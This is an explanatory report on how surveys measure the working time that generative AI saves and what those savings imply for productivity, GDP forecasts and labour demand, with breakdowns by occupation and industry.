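# Augmentation versus automation of white-collar work: what generative AI time savings imply for productivity and labour demand

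## What time savings, productivity and labour demand mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. It reached ordinary offices after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and office workers now use it for tasks such as drafting letters, summarising documents and writing code. White-collar work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs, makes up about 62 percent of US employment. To study how generative AI affects this work, some economists ask workers how much time it saves them, while others forecast how much it will add to total economic output.

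By workers' own estimates, generative AI saved about 2.2 percent of the hours worked by employed Americans aged 18 to 64 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Forecasts for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, are much larger and hard to reconcile with that figure. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* spreads that rise over ten years, while J.P. Morgan puts the possible gain as high as 10 percent.

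The 2.2 percent is a current estimate for one country, measured in hours, while the 7 to 10 percent is a prediction for the world, measured in output, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the gap is wide enough to need explaining, and neither is an estimate of how many people employers will want. Goldman Sachs thinks AI is more likely to complement most jobs than to replace them, whereas an analyst at J.P. Morgan saw a possible "mass-scale white-collar job realignment" four to eight years off.

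Academic economists do not agree either. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for urgent work to understand what AI is doing, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'*. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and practised forecasters, and found that they differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it will arrive.

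### The terms

A task is a type of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A claims handler at an insurance company reads claims, checks them against the policy, writes to customers and occasionally inspects damage. AI may be excellent at writing the letters but useless for the inspections, so economists prefer to count tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn analysed tasks instead of whole occupations, in work that predates generative AI, estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to between 9 and 14 percent across OECD countries.

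Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies a common test, which counts a task as exposed if generative AI can cut the time it takes by at least half with no difference in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. The claims handler's letters are exposed by this test even if her employer blocks every chatbot. Actual use is more uneven. More than 80 percent of US occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

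Time savings are the extra hours a worker would have needed to do the same work without AI, usually given as a share of hours worked. If the handler works 40 hours and would have needed 41 without AI, she has saved one hour, or 2.5 percent, but her working week is no shorter. The saving is relative to a hypothetical week without AI, and only she can estimate it. Bick and colleagues count people who don't use AI as saving nothing, so their 2.2 percent is an average over users and non-users.

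Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a claims office settles 500 claims in 1,000 hours, and later settles 520 in the same number of hours, its labour productivity has risen by 4 percent. By comparison, US labour productivity outside farming and government rose 2.3 percent in 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). Saving time does not always raise labour productivity. If our handler spends her saved hour on a longer lunch, she has a time saving of 2.5 percent, but the office's output per hour has not changed.

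Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital includes buildings, machines and software. If the insurer buys faster computers and settles more claims, labour productivity rises, but TFP rises only if the extra claims are worth more than the computers cost. If the same people find a better way to work on the same computers, the whole gain counts as TFP growth. TFP growth is scarcer than labour productivity growth. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) reports that US TFP grew just 0.32 percent in the four quarters to the end of 2025.

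Labour demand is the number of workers or hours employers want at a given wage. If an insurer wanted 100 claims handlers last year and wants 90 at the same pay today, its demand for labour has fallen, even if it has dismissed nobody and only stopped replacing those who leave.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the usual US calculations. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as premises, software and firms. Economists use the labour share to convert extra labour into extra output. If saved time amounts to 2.2 percent more labour, working with the same equipment, output rises by roughly 0.6 times 2.2, or 1.3 percent, so the gap to 7 percent is larger than it first appears. The labour share can also change. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* summarises a framework by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo in which firms divide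 tasks between labour and capital, and the labour share falls when machines take over tasks faster than new tasks for people appear. A new task is work that did not exist before the technology arrived, such as checking an AI system's claim decisions for errors.

That division of tasks underlies the distinction between augmentation and automation, which is central to the argument about jobs. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker who still performs the task, so a handler who edits AI drafts produces more letters in an hour. Automation means that AI performs the task itself, so the letters go out without a handler and the work passes from labour to capital.

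### Levels and growth rates

Forecasters state the effect of AI on GDP in two ways, which readers often confuse. A level effect is how far GDP ends up above the path it would have followed without AI. A growth effect is a change in GDP's annual growth rate.

An economy that would grow 2 percent a year without AI would increase its output from 100 to about 122 in ten years. A level effect of 7 percent would raise that to about 130, which requires growth of about 2.7 percent a year. So 7 percent more GDP after a decade equals 0.7 points of extra growth a year for that decade. Ten percent more requires close to one extra point a year.

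If growth drops back to 2 percent after year ten, the economy stays 7 percent ahead of its old path. If the extra 0.7 points persist, the lead reaches about 14 percent after twenty years and keeps growing. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb to illustrate the temporary case. Output per hour grew faster while homes and workplaces were installing electric light. Once the market was saturated, growth returned to its earlier rate, but the level of output per hour stayed permanently higher. A technology raises growth for longer if it keeps prompting further inventions, as the electric dynamo did, or if it makes research more productive, as the microscope did. Whether generative AI is more like the light bulb or the other two is still an open question, and a ten-year forecast doesn't settle it.

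Confusing annual growth effects with cumulative effects can make similar projections look far apart. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, as Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, expects AI to raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. The second figure is fifteen times the first, but 0.1 points a year compounds to about 1 percent in ten years, so the two projections are fairly close. Other gaps remain after conversion. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries, or about 4 to 14 percent after a decade.

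The survey figure is a level too. Time savings of 2.2 percent compare today's work with the same work done without AI, and if the figure stayed at 2.2 percent for another year, it would add nothing to that year's growth. In Bick and colleagues' series, savings rose from 1.8 percent of hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later, an increase of a little under 0.4 points. That yearly increase, not the 2.2 percent level, is the figure to compare with the forecast of 0.7 points of extra growth a year, although the increase is measured in hours and the forecast in output.

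### From minutes saved to jobs

Several steps connect the time saved on a task to the number of workers employers want: hours saved in a week, the firm's output and the economy's output. A large effect at one step can shrink to very little by the next, and at a few steps it can grow. Job losses therefore cannot be inferred directly from exposure to AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against a similar inference and treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages.

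Minutes saved on a task add up to hours a week only if the worker does the task often and doesn't spend the saved time checking what the AI wrote. Saving twenty minutes per letter frees an hour a week for someone who writes three letters a week, but only about five minutes a week for someone who writes one a month. Total savings are correspondingly uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that 9 percent of US workers account for more than half of all the hours saved.

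Saved hours raise a firm's output only if someone uses them productively. Workers may instead ease up, particularly where the employer doesn't know how much time AI is saving or that anyone is using it at all. The St. Louis Fed raises this possibility about its own economists' estimates, but expects the slack to be short-lived because firms will come to demand more from people who have the tools. A claims handler may also use the time to write a better letter, which benefits the customer but may not appear in a count of claims settled. Executives seem to face a similar measurement problem. In a survey of US executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive.

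A firm's output can also rise without workers reporting any saved time. If the insurer fully automates its letters and lays off the people who wrote them, no one is left doing that task to report in a survey how much time AI saved. The St. Louis Fed notes that estimates based on worker surveys miss such gains and may therefore be too low. Survey figures can thus understate output gains from automation, as well as overstate gains when workers use the time saved to ease up.

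Gains at some firms raise national output only if they are more than business taken from competitors, and only in proportion to those firms' share of the economy. An insurer that uses AI to win customers from a rival grows, but the country may have no more insurance than before. Arnon estimates that generative AI could substantially affect about 40 percent of current GDP, so a 5 percent gain across all of that 40 percent would be a 2 percent gain overall. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* (2026) calls it "an open question" how soon and how far gains in particular firms and occupations will appear in national productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect on aggregate productivity growth small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly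 to causes that predate generative AI.

Whether higher output per worker raises or lowers the number of workers employers want depends on how much more customers buy. If an insurer's 100 claims handlers settle 10,000 claims a month and AI lets each of them settle 10% more, the insurer needs about 91 handlers for the same number of claims. If cheaper policies attract enough new customers to raise claims to 12,000, it needs about 109. Once a task is automated, it needs few extra people however many customers arrive, so any growth in hiring has to come from the tasks people still do or from new ones. Karger and colleagues note that standard models leave the short-run effect of rapid technological change on employment indeterminate.

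## How surveys measure the time that generative AI saves

The estimate that generative AI saves 2.2 percent of American working hours is based on one question in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Its designers started the survey in 2020 to track the labour market through the pandemic, and added questions about generative AI in 2024. About 5,000 people answer each wave, and the survey takes them about ten minutes, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (2025).

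### A question about an imaginary week

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed people from a Qualtrics panel of about 15 million, whose members are paid $1.65 to $2.75 per survey. People who volunteer for online surveys may also be quicker to try a chatbot, so the researchers try to keep the sample representative. They copy the core questions of the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and weight the answers so that the sample matches the government's on age, education, occupation and many other characteristics. They also exclude anyone who rushes through the survey or won't promise to answer thoughtfully.

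Weighting can't correct for panel members' enthusiasm for technology, but comparison with an outside survey suggests they aren't unusually enthusiastic, at least judging by ChatGPT use. The Pew Research Center, which samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The RPS found 29 percent at least six months later, when use should have been higher.

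Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Those with jobs then state whether they use it for work, how many days they used it for work last week, and how long they used it on those days. Only people who used it for work last week get the question about time savings, whose wording appears in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). They are reminded how many hours they worked and asked to "imagine that LAST WEEK you did not have access to Generative AI". They are then asked "How many additional hours of work would you have needed" if they still had "to complete the same amount of work".

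The respondent can choose less than one hour, one, two, three, four, or more than four hours. There is no option for zero or for time lost by using AI.

Because the question compares whole weeks, the answer should already allow for time spent writing prompts and correcting the output. The condition that the amount of work stay the same is a bigger problem, because it can bias answers in either direction. If AI helps a claims handler write clearer letters in the same time as before, her accurate answer is close to zero, and the survey misses the improvement. The St. Louis Fed acknowledges this limitation. The condition can also inflate answers. If she uses AI to translate a hospital report from Portuguese, she might report saving the day it would have taken her with a dictionary, even though she would otherwise have passed the report to a colleague. People may also misjudge how long even ordinary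 tasks take, which better wording wouldn't fix.

### From answers to a national figure

The St. Louis Fed reports that in November 2024, 33.0 percent of users said generative AI saved them an hour or less a week, 26.4 percent said two hours, 20.1 percent said three and 20.5 percent said four or more. The average saving was 5.4 percent of users' work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Each user's saving is measured as a share of their own hours, so two hours saved count for twice as much in a 20-hour week as in a 40-hour week.

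The estimate's main weakness is that the top answer is open-ended. Counting the four groups as one, two, three and four hours gives an average of 2.3 hours, very near the published figure, so that figure seems to be based on little more than four hours each for the top group. If people in that group saved eight hours each, the average would be 3.1 hours. This matters because, as Lazer and colleagues found, a small minority of workers accounts for much of the total saving.

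The national figure counts non-users as zero, which is nearly right by definition, because people lose no time when they lose a tool they didn't use. It also counts occasional users as zero if they didn't use AI in the previous week. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, but only 39.2 percent had used it in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. An occasional user's savings are counted in the weeks when she uses AI, and she counts as zero in the others, so a large sample should still get the average right.

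The rule does miss people who benefit from AI without using it themselves. The claims handler, for example, may have read a colleague's AI-written summary instead of a long file. Others may use software with built-in AI without realising it.

### The rise since late 2024

The table shows the full series for employed adults, which Bick and colleagues updated in August 2026, alongside the share who use generative AI for work at all.

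| Quarter | Work hours saved, all workers (%) | Workers who use generative AI for their job (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41 | 31.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62 | 32.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81 | 35.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75 | 37.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00 | 40.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16 | 43.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17 | 45.2 |

Fewer than 1,000 AI users answered the question on time savings in November 2024, so small changes from one quarter to the next may be noise, including the dip in the third quarter of 2025 and the near standstill in the spring of 2026. The rise of a little more than half over the whole period is too large to dismiss as noise.

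The increase in total time saved could have come from more people using AI or from each user saving more. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI in the past week, and the total saving was 2.17 percent of all work hours. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average saving of about 5.5 percent of each user's hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. This assumes that users work average hours, but they probably work slightly longer, which would bring the figure closer to 5.4 percent. Users in November 2024 also saved 5.4 percent, so the saving per user has hardly changed.

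The comparison depends on how many people used AI in November 2024, a number that Bick and colleagues later revised. They originally asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and then whether they used it. In August 2025 they ran an experiment, described in the online appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, in which they asked a randomly chosen group about use first. In that group 88 percent said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 80 percent under the old order. Some people may have denied knowing about it, guessing that this would shorten the questionnaire. The correction raised the estimated share of workers who had used AI in the previous week in November 2024 from about 22 percent to 26.4 percent.

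On the corrected figures, the number of weekly users had grown by almost half by the second quarter of 2026, while the saving per user had risen from 5.3 to 5.5 percent. If the saving per user had stayed at 5.3 percent, the total time saved would still have reached 2.1 percent of hours, so about nine-tenths of the rise in the total came from more people using AI. On the uncorrected figures, the saving per user would have fallen, and new users would account for the entire rise.

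That is a little surprising, given how much the models improved over those eighteen months. One possible reason is that people who take up AI late have less use for it, so they pull the average down even as earlier users save more. Another is that the survey's top answer is "four hours or more", which would hide any improvement among people who already save more than that. The share of users who gave that answer rose from 20.5 percent in November 2024 to 23 percent in the 2025 waves.

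### Savings per hour of AI use

The RPS also provides an estimate of the time people spend using AI, which can be used to calculate how much time an hour of use saves. According to The FRED Blog, AI assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 2.17 by 6.3 gives 0.34, so work that takes an hour with AI would take about an hour and 20 minutes without it.

For November 2024, Bick and colleagues estimate a gain of 30 percent per hour of use, after giving more weight to the hours of better-paid workers. They point out that the average gain in several randomised experiments was 27 percent. The similarity is encouraging, although the experiments, unlike the survey, covered only particular tasks.

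The number of assisted hours is much less certain than a figure like 6.3 percent suggests, because respondents give broad answers here too, such as "between 15 minutes and 1 hour per day". Bick and colleagues take the example of someone who gives that answer, works 40 hours over five days, and used AI on several of those days but not all. She may have used it for as little as half an hour in the week (15 minutes on two days) or as much as four hours (an hour on four days), which is between 1.3 and 10 percent of her working time.

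Bick and colleagues estimate that workers overall spent 2.0 to 8.1 percent of their work hours using generative AI in the 2025 waves. Total savings averaged about 1.7 percent of work hours in those waves, so an hour of AI use could have saved between 13 and 52 minutes. The middle of the range again implies about 20 minutes. The estimates show no sign that an hour of AI use saved more time in 2026 than in 2025, but a measure this rough could easily miss a modest improvement.

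Comparing occupations does not narrow the range much. In November 2024, workers in occupations where AI was used for 10 percentage points more of work time saved 1.7 points more of their hours. In the 2025 data, the figure was 3.5 points. Some of that increase may come from using narrower occupation categories.

### The Census Bureau's version

In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked a very similar question in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, and it did let people answer that AI had saved no time or had cost them some. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, these were the answers from people who had used AI at work in the previous week:

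| Time saved in the last week | Share of users (%) |
|---|---|
| Needed more time with AI | 3 |
| None | 10 |
| Less than one hour | 25 |
| One to two hours | 31 |
| Three to four hours | 15 |
| More than four hours | 15 |

About 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of the 11 work tasks on the bureau's list, and 70 percent of those had used it in the previous week. Weekly users were therefore 38.5 percent of all workers, almost the same share as in the RPS. The agreement is partly coincidental, because the bureau defines AI more broadly, to include machine learning and voice recognition. Someone who dictates notes to her phone could count as a user in the Census survey but not in the RPS.

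The bureau did not publish an average saving, but a rough estimate can be made by assuming the midpoint of each range, five hours for the top group, and a loss of one hour for people who needed more time. On these assumptions, users saved a little over 1.8 hours a week on average, or about 4.6 percent of a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, the saving was about 1.8 percent of hours. The assumptions are crude and the definition differs from the one in the RPS, but the result is not far below the RPS figure of 2.2 percent.

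The Census answers also help to estimate the error caused by the RPS having no option for zero. Suppose 10 percent of AI users in the RPS saved nothing and another 3 percent lost an hour, and that all of them ticked "less than 1 additional hour" and were counted as saving half an hour. The average saving per user would then be about a tenth of an hour too high, and correcting it would lower the national figure from 2.17 to roughly 2.1 percent. A list on which every answer is a saving may also encourage people to think they must have saved something, and that effect is harder to estimate. Still, the missing zero probably matters less than the open-ended top answer, which makes the estimate too low.

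### Why some surveys give far larger numbers

Other surveys have reported savings many times as large. In December 2024, Hartley and co-authors surveyed 4,278 US adults for a Stanford University and World Bank project, asking how long common work tasks take with and without generative AI. Across 18 types of task, the average reported time was more than 60 percent lower with AI. For writing, for example, it fell from 80 minutes to 25.

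Much of the gap between 60 percent and 2.2 percent arises because the figures are shares of different totals. The 60 percent is a share of the time a task would take without AI, whereas the 2.2 percent is a share of all workers' weekly hours, including meetings, phone calls and the work of people who never use AI. If the claims handler saves 60 percent of the time on letters that used to take two hours of her 40-hour week, she saves 3 percent of her week. If only two in five people in her office save that much and the rest save nothing, the office saves 1.2 percent of its working time.

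But the difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap. When AI cuts the time for a task by 60 percent, an hour's work with AI replaces two and a half hours without it, saving an hour and a half. The RPS implies a saving of about 20 minutes per assisted hour. If that saving were an hour and a half, the total would be about 9.5 percent of all work hours, more than four times the actual estimate.

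The rest of the gap probably comes from what people have in mind when they answer. Someone thinking of a task she does with AI is likely to pick one where it works well, and a simple average across types of task isn't weighted by how often she does each. If she thinks back over a whole week instead, she should also include the prompts that led nowhere and the drafts she had to rewrite. The weekly question is therefore better for estimating national savings, though the task figures may be reasonable for tasks that suit AI.

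In OpenAI's survey of its enterprise customers, companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff, the reported saving was 40 to 60 minutes a day. Goldman Sachs economists also put the saving for enterprise users at nearly an hour a day in their AI Adoption Tracker for March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Over five days, 40 to 60 minutes a day amounts to 3.3 to 5 hours, or about 8 to 12 percent of a 40-hour week, against 5.5 percent for RPS users. The enterprise figure is therefore roughly one and a half to two times the RPS figure, a smaller gap than the task survey's, which was more than fourfold per hour of use.

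Differences in who was sampled explain a good part of this. Employers who pay for ChatGPT presumably buy it for employees who have some use for it, and those employees don't have to hide it from their managers. The RPS counts anyone who used AI at work at least once in the week. Its daily users are more like OpenAI's customers. In the 2025 waves, 36 percent of them saved four hours or more, compared with 23 percent of all users. An employee who saves an hour a day would tick "more than 4 additional hours", as would one who saves six or ten hours a week, so the RPS can't distinguish between them.

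The form of the question may also contribute, because people who estimate minutes per day may be thinking of a day on which they used AI. Multiplying by five then overstates the weekly saving for anyone who uses it on fewer than five days. OpenAI also sells the product, so it has an interest in a high number. The figure of 40 to 60 minutes could still be right for committed users at companies that have bought the tool, but it is a poor guide to the average worker. If everyone who used AI in a given week saved 50 minutes a day, the national total would be about 4 percent of hours, nearly double the RPS estimate.

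### Why firms report less use than workers

Survey estimates of AI use differ widely depending on whether they count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. Census Bureau data show that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, while in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior leaders at US firms, those that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of the labour force.

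Allen thinks that most of the difference comes from whom each survey samples and what it counts. A count of firms gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a national insurer. If nine firms have five employees each, another has 200, and only the large one adopts AI, the adoption rate is 10 percent of firms, but that firm employs 82 percent of the workers. Not everyone there will use AI, so the share of workers who do will fall in between. The three figures Allen compares can therefore all be right.

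Managers may also not know that their staff use AI. A claims handler can open ChatGPT in a browser without asking anyone, and her employer may truthfully report that the firm has not adopted AI. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, who recalls something similar in the early 2010s. Employees who disliked their company's document system signed up for Box on their own, and the IT department often wasn't involved for the first couple of years.

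Even a manager who knows about such use may not think it important enough to report. Allen also mentions how the questions are framed and the wish to give a respectable answer, which could push executives' and employees' answers in different directions. An executive may want the firm to look modern, while an employee may not want to admit that a chatbot wrote her report.

Multiplying the time each user saves by the share of establishments that have adopted AI does not give a reliable estimate of the time saved across all workers. Fortune's article reports both Goldman's figure of an hour saved per day and a Census finding that fewer than 19 percent of US establishments have adopted AI. An hour is 12.5 percent of an eight-hour day, and 19 percent of that is 2.4 percent, which is very close to the RPS estimate, but only by coincidence. The share of establishments understates the share of workers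 who use AI, and an hour a day overstates the average user's saving because it is typical only of committed users.

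## Which occupations and industries report the largest savings

Americans in computing jobs say generative AI saves them about 4.3 percent of their hours, roughly twice the national average, while people in sales report saving less than average. Bick and colleagues break down these RPS figures by occupation and industry. The table shows each group's average over the latest three quarters next to its average over the first three.

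| Group | Work hours saved, first three quarters (%) | Work hours saved, latest three quarters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All employed adults | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| *Occupations* | | |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Management | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Business and financial operations | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Sales | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Production | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *Industries* | | |
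| Information | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The latest three quarters end in the second quarter of 2026, or the first quarter for the information industry. In a 40-hour week, 4.3 percent is about an hour and 45 minutes, and 1.7 percent is about 40 minutes.

Time savings vary considerably among white-collar jobs. Managers save twice as much time as sales staff, who save no more than production workers, most of whom work in factories. The gap has also widened, because savings rose by about a percentage point in management and computing, and by slightly more in business and finance, but didn't rise in sales or production.

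An industry figure covers everyone who works in that industry, so a software company's receptionist counts under information and a hospital's accountant under health care. Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* charts the same survey for twenty industries and shows the lowest savings, around 1 percent, in public administration, utilities, mining and hospitality. Poleg argues that savings depend on how much of the work involves handling information, not on how modern the industry is.

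Single-quarter figures are too erratic for comparisons like these. Bick and colleagues report that savings in administrative and support services, which include temp agencies, cleaning firms and security companies, rose from 1.27 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 3.49 percent in the second. It is hard to believe that savings there nearly tripled in three months while the national figure stayed flat. About 3,700 workers answer each wave. Spread evenly over twenty industries, that is about 180 people per industry, of whom about 70 would have used AI in the previous week, so a modest number of unusual answers can change an industry's result substantially.

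This industry averaged 1.8 percent over the latest three quarters, but the unusually high quarter raises that figure, since the four quarters before that quarter averaged 1.1 percent. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table therefore mean little, and sales, healthcare and production could rank in any order.

Computing workers save more time mainly because more of them use AI. Between 79 and 85 percent of programmers, software developers, network administrators and information security analysts use it for their jobs, compared with about 42 percent of all workers over the same period. Computing workers are about twice as likely to use AI and save about twice as many hours on average, so each user must save roughly as much time as users in other jobs.

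### Widespread but shallow use

The adoption rates for these detailed occupations come from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which covers 13,920 workers in four RPS waves between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers also wanted to know which tasks people use AI for, but they couldn't ask everyone about thousands of tasks. They matched the job title each respondent typed in to a standard occupation, then showed the respondent that occupation's ten most important tasks according to O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that lists about 2,000 work activities.

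Respondents ticked an average of 4.7 tasks that they perform, and AI users then ticked those that AI regularly helps with. If 100 claims handlers say they write to customers and 40 regularly use AI for it, the adoption rate for that task is 40 percent. The rate doesn't show how much of the task AI does or whether it saves time. It also misses built-in AI that people don't notice, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

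One study calls current AI use "widespread but shallow". Occupations in which at least a fifth of workers use AI account for over 80 percent of workers, but those with adoption rates above 70 percent account for only about 16 percent. Adoption is lower for individual tasks. Over 40 percent of tasks have adoption rates above 20 percent, but fewer than 3 percent have rates above 50 percent, and none has a rate above 70 percent.

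The share of workers in an occupation who use AI can be much higher than the share who use it for any single task, because workers use it for different tasks. If a job consists of three tasks and half the workers use AI for each, the share who use it for at least one could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

Computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of any occupation, at 87.3 percent, and chief executives, financial advisors and public relations specialists are all at about 80 percent. Animal caretakers have the lowest, at 5.3 percent. Among tasks, reading documents for technical information has the highest rate, at 61.3 percent, followed by preparing research reports at 60.7 percent. No one in the survey reported using AI to drive a truck or to collect biological specimens from patients.

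Epoch AI's survey *One in five workers delegate work to AI* covers ten broad tasks. The share of workers using AI ranges from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing systems and software. Where AI helped with part of a task, workers reported saving time in only 37 percent of cases.

AI companies' chatbot records and the RPS differ on what people use AI for. Editing written materials accounts for more than 15 percent of the ChatGPT messages that OpenAI classified, but only 0.1 percent of AI use in the RPS. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the difference to missing context in the chat records. Under O*NET, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph is drafting a legal document, but software that classifies the conversation alone will probably label it editing. Only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Researchers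 who use chat records to estimate which occupations use AI most can therefore attribute one occupation's use to another.

### Where exposure scores go wrong

Exposure scores predict fairly well which occupations use AI most. Of the scores the St. Louis Fed tested, the one by Felten and co-authors predicts use best, explaining 53 percent of the variation between occupations. It compares the abilities an occupation requires with what AI systems can do. Eloundou and co-authors instead count the tasks on which AI could at least double a worker's productivity. Their score explains 50 percent of the variation if they assume very capable AI, but less than 5 percent if they assume the least capable. In South Korea, where 51.8 percent of workers use generative AI for work, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) also finds more use in occupations with higher exposure scores.

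To find the largest prediction errors, the researchers fitted a straight line relating actual use to the more generous Eloundou score across all occupations. The predicted rate below is the line's value at each occupation's score.

| Occupation | Predicted use (%) | Actual use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0 | 7.6 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0 | 16.8 |
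| Bank tellers | 51.8 | 18.1 |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0 | 30.1 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61.0 | 34.4 |
| Chief executives | 52.4 | 79.7 |
| Special education teachers | 38.6 | 70.9 |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5 | 60.7 |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 20.6 | 49.0 |

Clerical workers use AI far less than expected from their exposure to it. A medical secretary spends much of the day on letters and records, which AI handles well, but the records are confidential and mistakes can harm patients. The researchers also suspect that many clerical workers have limited technical skills and little reason to experiment. Workers show the same caution when checking documents for accuracy or compliance. Only 7.9 percent of people who do this task use AI for it, against a predicted 27.6 percent.

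AI can affect receptionists' jobs even though they make little use of it, because an employer can install software that answers the phone.

Workers who use AI more than exposure scores predict tend to have more freedom to decide how they do their work. A special education teacher can plan lessons with a chatbot at home, and a repairer can ask one what an error code means. Exposure scores can easily miss such uses because both jobs are still mostly physical or face to face.

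Some of the gaps are probably noise, since the study includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. At that size, a rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and the largest gaps will tend to come from the least typical samples. The figures for dry cleaners and construction equipment operators may well fall as more people respond. The clerical finding is more convincing because the same pattern appears in several related occupations.

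### Why exposure is a poor guide to individuals

An exposure score can rank occupations well and still predict poorly which workers use AI. Suppose 60 percent of workers in one occupation use AI and 30 percent in another of the same size, and the score predicts both rates perfectly. The score then explains all the variation between the two occupations but only 9 percent of the variation between individual workers, because each occupation contains many users and many non-users.

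The two best exposure scores explain 8 to 9 percent of the variation in who uses AI, according to the St. Louis Fed. Even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18 percent.

Individual habits matter much more. The task itself explained 11 percent of the variation in whether workers used AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to 13 percent, and adding each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44 percent. Some of that last increase could come from people who tick every box in a survey, or from employers who supply or forbid AI tools, but the researchers think learning plays a large role, because someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task needs less effort to try it on another.

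In one of several tests of this idea, current users who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. This is weak evidence on its own, since people who start early may like the technology more.

A second test, meant to get around that problem, uses data on how often other people use AI for each worker's other tasks. A claims handler whose duties happen to include writing reports, for which many people use AI, has more reason to learn it than a colleague whose duties don't. If learning carries over, she should also use AI more for the tasks they share. The estimates imply that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points.

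The test assumes that enthusiasts don't seek out jobs with AI-friendly tasks. The researchers control for broad occupation, but people in the same detailed occupation have tasks too similar to give a reliable estimate. Learning is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. If it is right, AI use should keep spreading within occupations even if the models stop improving.

### A small share of workers saves most of the hours

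Savings are even more uneven than use. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026 for Northeastern University's AI & Society Survey. They found that 55 percent of workers use AI for work less than once a month or not at all, while 33 percent use it at least once a month and save at least an hour a week. The 9 percent of workers who report saving eight hours or more a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

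The U.S. Census Bureau's figures imply almost the same concentration. If we again use the midpoint of each range and five hours for the top group, about 8 percent of workers account for half the hours saved. But the two surveys differ on how much the top group saves. In the Census data, only about 6 percent of workers saved more than four hours in the previous week, so it seems unlikely that 9 percent regularly save eight. Lazer and colleagues rely on an online sample that isn't random, and some respondents may be exaggerating. The finding that a few workers save most of the hours is more reliable than the figure of eight hours each.

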